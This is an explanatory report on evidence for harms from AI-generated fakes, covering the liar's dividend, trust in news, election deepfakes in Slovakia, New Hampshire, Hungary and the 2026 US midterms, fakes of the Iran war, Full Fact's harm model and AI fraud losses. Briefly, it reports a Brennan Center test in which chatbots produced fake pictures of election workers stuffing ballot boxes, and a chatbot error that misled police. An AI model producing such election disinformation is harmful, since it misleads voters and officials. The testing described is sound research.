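A politician caught in a scandal can try to collect the liar's dividend by calling the evidence fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether it helps politicians to falsely dismiss a real scandal as misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about real scandals involving politicians from a text report or a video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Others read an apology or saw no response.

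A politician's false denial of a scandal raised support among people of different parties when the scandal was reported in text, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent. It largely failed when the scandal was shown on video. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media, and in one experiment a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

Politicians could call a newspaper report false long before language models existed, so the part of the dividend that the experiments confirmed doesn't depend on AI. The newer excuse, that a video is a deepfake, mostly didn't work, but these experiments predate the spread of realistic AI video. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) described such claims as "currently less believable" than attempts to discredit text. Now that anyone can make a realistic video in minutes, the excuse may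 work better, and someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

The participants also heard the denial only once and answered straight away. In a real scandal, journalists and opponents would challenge the denial for weeks, but the politician could keep repeating it.

### Less trust but more reading

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, describes a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, that showed randomly chosen readers how difficult it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in the news fell by 0.1. They also trusted the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself less, but they did not give up on the news.

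Yet they read it more, and their daily visits to the paper's website and app rose by 2.5 per cent in the immediate aftermath. After five months, 1.1 per cent more of them were still subscribers, which Campante and colleagues equate with a drop of about a third in cancellations. Roughly 33 of every 1,000 subscribers would have cancelled without the exercise, and about 22 did so with it. The researchers' explanation is that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when people find it harder to judge things for themselves, even if they trust it a little less.

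The participants already read a respected newspaper, and people who don't may react to the same worry by avoiding news. The experiment also tested a reminder about AI images, not months of running into fakes. One author works for the newspaper, which benefits from the finding, although visits and cancellations are harder to bias than survey answers. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a fall in surveyed trust as proof that people have turned away from reliable news.

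### The effects of alarm

Warnings about disinformation can themselves affect public debate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, gave some Americans a text that stressed the dangers of disinformation without qualification, and others a balanced text that also explained its limited reach and influence. The alarming text made people see disinformation as more dangerous and increased their support for heavy restrictions on online speech. The balanced text made people see it as less dangerous and did not increase support for restrictions.

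Whether more support for restrictions is a harm depends on how large the danger is and what one thinks of the restrictions. The result is troubling mainly because the alarming text left out evidence that would have changed readers' judgement. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that people who saw a greater threat were less satisfied with democracy, but this is a correlation, and dissatisfied people may be more willing to believe that democracy is under attack.

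*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,305 people and concludes that warnings about misinformation can also make accurate news seem less credible. Most of the news people read is accurate, so a general warning to be suspicious will often make them doubt true stories.

Part of the alarm about misinformation comes from people's belief that others fall for it easily. *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) linked the two in surveys in Britain and the United States. The same belief can tempt people to attribute their opponents' views to bots.

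In October 2026, after Ukrainian strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, viral posts concerning the German party AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement claimed that Russian bots had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, also found that the evidence didn't support the claims. People who believed the posts could conclude that many supporters of these groups had never existed, although all three win millions of real votes.

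## What harm has been documented in elections, wars and daily life?

Losing money to fraud is the best-documented harm blamed on AI fakes. Nobody has shown that a fake changed the result of a national election, despite gloomy forecasts before the elections of 2024 and 2026. For wars, there are counts of fakes and their views, but almost no evidence of how the fakes affected the people who saw them.

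### Elections in 2023 and 2024

In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. That year's American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

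Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Progressive Slovakia got 18 per cent of the vote and lost to Smer, which got 23 per cent. Smer, led by Robert Fico, opposed military aid to Ukraine. Some foreign commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

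In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) doubted this account, arguing that Slovak voters were already receptive to pro-Russian messages for reasons that had little to do with AI, including low trust in institutions. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it. About three million people voted, so to explain the whole gap between the parties, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer or keep about 150,000 of Šimečka's supporters at home, which would be a very large effect for one audio clip.

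Fake calls in New Hampshire are better documented because investigators found the man behind them. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, an imitation of President Biden's voice told people by phone to save their vote for November. State officials estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning them and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

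The call's effect on turnout is unknown. If it kept one in every 100 recipients at home, even 25,000 calls would have prevented only 250 votes, in a Democratic primary with more than 120,000 votes. Biden won easily, although his name wasn't on the ballot.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024) examined every case in a collection kept by the magazine *WIRED*. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The cost was modest, typically a few hundred dollars at most, so AI wasn't necessary for any of them.

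That argument is strong for a single fake but weaker for a thousand. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and every person hired is a possible witness. The collection also contains only cases that journalists noticed.

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, but no clear sign that it had made any result differ from what the polls predicted. They later counted 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election of 2024 and 11 in the European and French elections combined. After the American election that November, they found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result, but warned that there was too little data to be sure.

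Comparing election results with polls can reveal only large effects, because polls are often wrong by two or three points. A fake that moved the vote by half a point would go unnoticed. The main election scandal of late 2024, in Romania, was mostly about suspicious accounts and undeclared money rather than deepfakes.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertisements in 2024 and a great deal in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has published running totals:

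| Counted up to | AI advertisements | Money spent on showing them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million |
| After the election | not given | $187 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and the third from Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). The last comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which doesn't say who did the counting. It was probably the Wesleyan Media Project. Deck reports that spending rose more than 3,000 times since 2024, which fits the project's figure of $50,000 for that election, as given in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026).

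The Wesleyan Media Project found the advertisements by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having its staff flag pictures that looked artificial. It calls the result an undercount because AI use is often impossible to spot. But the dollar figures can also overstate AI's role, because they include the whole cost of showing a 30-second spot even if it contains only one AI picture. The count includes advertisements that AI only "enhanced", and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the 220 as made at least in part with AI. Most of the money went to television stations and websites, and very little to making the pictures.

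Total advertising spending in the 2026 campaign had passed 7 billion dollars by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). If this total and the total for known AI advertisements cover the same kinds of advertising, the AI advertisements made up less than 3 per cent of the spending.

Republicans used these advertisements far more than Democrats did. In the September count, Republican-aligned sponsors accounted for 83 per cent of the spending and Democratic-aligned ones for 14 per cent. By the end, Deck reports, 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Because the project relied partly on news reports, it was more likely to find provocative advertisements than dull ones. This could exaggerate the difference if one party made more of the provocative kind.

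### Open advertising and covert deception

Viewers can usually find out who paid for AI-generated campaign advertisements, unlike the influence operations of Russia, Iran or China. Any deception is about what a candidate said or did. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, seemed to call radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that he had never filmed it. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI advertisements about him. PolitiFact reported that in one he appeared to announce that Jesus "was a radical feminist".

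Many viewers will take the second video as mockery, but the first is easier to mistake for a real recording. An AI label would help, but in the September count, 69 per cent of the advertisements, with 78 per cent of the spending, didn't disclose that they used AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a share of over 70 per cent in October. No federal law requires a label. At least 29 states ban or restrict AI in campaign advertising, according to FiftyPlusOne, but their rules differ. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes many of the missing labels to these differences.

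Talarico also faced covert deception in the false October video that researchers linked to a Russian network. He won the seat.

### What happened on 3 November

Republicans did badly in the midterms even though most of the AI advertisements were theirs. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, lists Talarico among the candidates deepfakes targeted most. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also concluded that neither the advertisements nor foreign interference seemed to sway voters, though experts told the broadcaster that the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

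The results rule out that AI advertising wins elections by itself, but they provide little evidence about smaller effects. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and the overall outcome could have been the same whether the advertisements gained it a few votes, lost it a few or made no difference. Measuring what AI added would require showing some voters an AI advertisement and others an ordinary one with the same message, and nobody seems to have published such a test from this campaign.

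In a March Marist poll reported by FiftyPlusOne, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms, and it did. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested whether chatbots would produce pictures to match election conspiracy theories. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all made them, including pictures of election workers stuffing ballot boxes, Xinhua reports. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots also failed to recognise AI pictures, sometimes even their own.

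Those tests showed what people could make, but not what they would make or who would believe it. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the election results had raised tensions in online political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. Bode and Groome write that election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset and worry that AI content will erode it.

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 went much the same way. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies openly used AI videos against the opposition leader, Péter Magyar. A senior aide to Orbán shared one in which Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Another showed a girl waiting for her father and then soldiers executing him, to warn that the opposition would drag Hungary into war. Magyar's party won by a wide margin and ended Orbán's 16 years in power. Both Fidesz and the Republicans were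 in government and had other reasons to lose, so the two cases don't show that AI attacks backfire.

### Fakes from the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and fake pictures and videos of the war appeared within hours. The *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated pictures and videos in about the first two weeks. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, estimated that AI fakes about the war had been viewed hundreds of millions of times in total.

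The first figure is a minimum, because reporters can count only what they find and recognise. The second counts views rather than people, and includes views by people who recognised the fakes.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe several of these fakes. One showed Iranian soldiers, one of them with three hands, leading American airmen away from a crashed stealth bomber. Another supposedly showed a satellite brought down by an Iranian missile, although such an attack would have left debris that governments and companies could detect. A third showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire.

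The researchers judged the Burj Khalifa picture to have little potential for harm. They argued that people in Dubai could see the tower was intact, and that those elsewhere who believed the picture had no way to act on it. This seems to underestimate the possible harm abroad. People there can cancel flights, sell shares or panic about relatives, and a government's supporters may back a wider war if they believe it is winning. False claims about foreign events may also be easier to believe, because most people know less about those events. These effects are possible, but nobody has published evidence that a particular fake changed how people acted in this war.

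Some of the fakes were propaganda, but others were made to earn money, because X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue. In early March, X said it would suspend users from these payments for 90 days if they posted AI videos of armed conflict without a label. People who make war videos for money have no reason to care which side benefits, so the number of fakes favouring one side is weak evidence of what that side's government was doing.

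### The 112 British cases

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, from Full Fact and the University of Westminster, have made the most systematic attempt to judge the harm from AI fakes in ordinary life. Their model puts each claim through four questions:

1. Is it substantively false, or only wrong in a detail?
2. If people believed it, could that lead to a consequence that matters?
3. Do enough people believe it for that to happen?
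4. Do those people have both the means and a motive to act?

Fact-checkers ask a series of yes-or-no questions about each claim and drop it at the first "no". They base their answers on 14 kinds of evidence, including audience size, comments and whether similar claims keep returning. Earlier research must also show that comparable claims have caused comparable harm.

An artificial picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody failed the first question because American forces really had captured him. A picture of Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed failed the second because he was no longer prime minister and the picture was unlikely to cause serious harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views but failed the third because most commenters called it fake. A fake video of Hurricane Melissa failed the fourth because most people who believed it lived far from the storm.

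The remaining 46 of the 112 claims had substantive potential for harm. One was a picture shared by Elon Musk of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which could have fed hostility towards migrants. In another, a deepfake of a real public health expert promoted menopause supplements. Many of the possible harms were broad and slow, such as weaker trust in the police or changed attitudes to climate policy, and these are the hardest to check.

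View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm, much like the collection as a whole. A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced that he was joining Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

The study rates potential harm, and its authors write that proving actual effects would take further research. Their evidence that people believed a claim comes largely from comments, and people who comment aren't typical viewers. Applying the model also takes judgement at every step, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that different users might reach different answers. The British team therefore had its ratings reviewed for consistency.

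The findings are further limited because the sample consists of fact-checks that Full Fact chose to publish. The 46 potentially harmful cases out of 112 therefore don't mean that 41 per cent of AI fakes in Britain are potentially harmful. The sample also contains no sexual deepfakes and only one item classed mainly as a scam, though both can severely harm individuals. AI use was beyond doubt in only 33 cases, and from the totals alone, anywhere from none to all of those could be potentially harmful.

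A few of the cases had visible consequences. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, a fake picture showed a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the attack, smiling while a woman painted blood on his face. People replied with antisemitic abuse, threats and accusations that he had staged his injuries. Some of them might have abused him without the picture, but the accusation of staging came directly from it.

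AI falsehoods have also misled people in authority. In December 2025, an AI video about a coup in France prompted an African leader to contact President Macron. In England, West Midlands Police used false information from a chatbot to help justify keeping fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match, and the chief constable apologised in January 2026. The false information was a chatbot error that officers didn't check, and nobody had set out to deceive them.

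### Money lost to impersonation

Fraud is better documented than other harms because victims can usually say what they saw, what they did next and how much money they lost. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues, and transferred about 25 million dollars to the fraudsters.

Scammers use celebrities in the same way. In one of the British cases, a fake news article claimed that Martin Lewis, a well-known personal finance adviser, had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency platform. The article encouraged readers to use the platform, and some commenters said they intended to. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues have no figure for how much, if anything, those people lost.

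Most official statistics don't separate AI fraud from other fraud. The Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in the United States in 2024, but that total includes scams that used no AI, such as callers who lied about working for a bank.

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 lists complaints involving AI separately. There were about 22,000, with losses of about 893 million dollars, out of nearly 21 billion for all complaints. That is about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The average loss was about twice as high when AI was involved, perhaps because fraudsters use it for bigger targets, or because people who lose more look harder at how it happened.

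The 893 million dollars could be too low, since many victims never report a fraud and others don't realise that a voice or photograph was artificial. It could also overstate the losses AI added, because it can include complaints with only a slight link to AI, such as a fake investment scheme that claims to trade with it, and because some victims would have lost their money to an ordinary lie. Nobody has an official figure for the losses that would not have happened without AI.

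Forecasts of AI fraud need the same caution. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from 12.3 billion dollars in 2023 to 40 billion in 2027. The starting figure is close to the 12.5 billion the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, so it can't plausibly cover only AI fraud, although people often quote the forecast as if it did.

### Ranking the harms

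The table ranks the harms by the strength of the evidence, with the best established first.

| Harm | Is the cause established? | Is the size established? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by impersonation | Yes, in individual cases | Partly: $893 million in one year's FBI complaints involving AI |
| Abuse of people shown in fakes | Yes, in individual cases | No |
| Bad decisions by misled officials | Yes, in a few cases | No, only scattered cases |
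| False beliefs about the war with Iran | Plausible, but not measured | Only views, in the hundreds of millions |
| Changed election results | No | No, but small effects could go unnoticed |
| Lasting loss of trust or shifts in attitude | No, only potential | No |

Investigators can trace the harms near the top because each case affects an identifiable person or organisation. Those near the bottom would be spread thinly over millions of people who also hear from newspapers, friends and politicians. A low place therefore reflects weak evidence and does not mean that the harm is small. A slight loss of trust across a whole country could matter more than all the recorded fraud, but researchers could detect it only by following the same people for years and knowing what they had seen.
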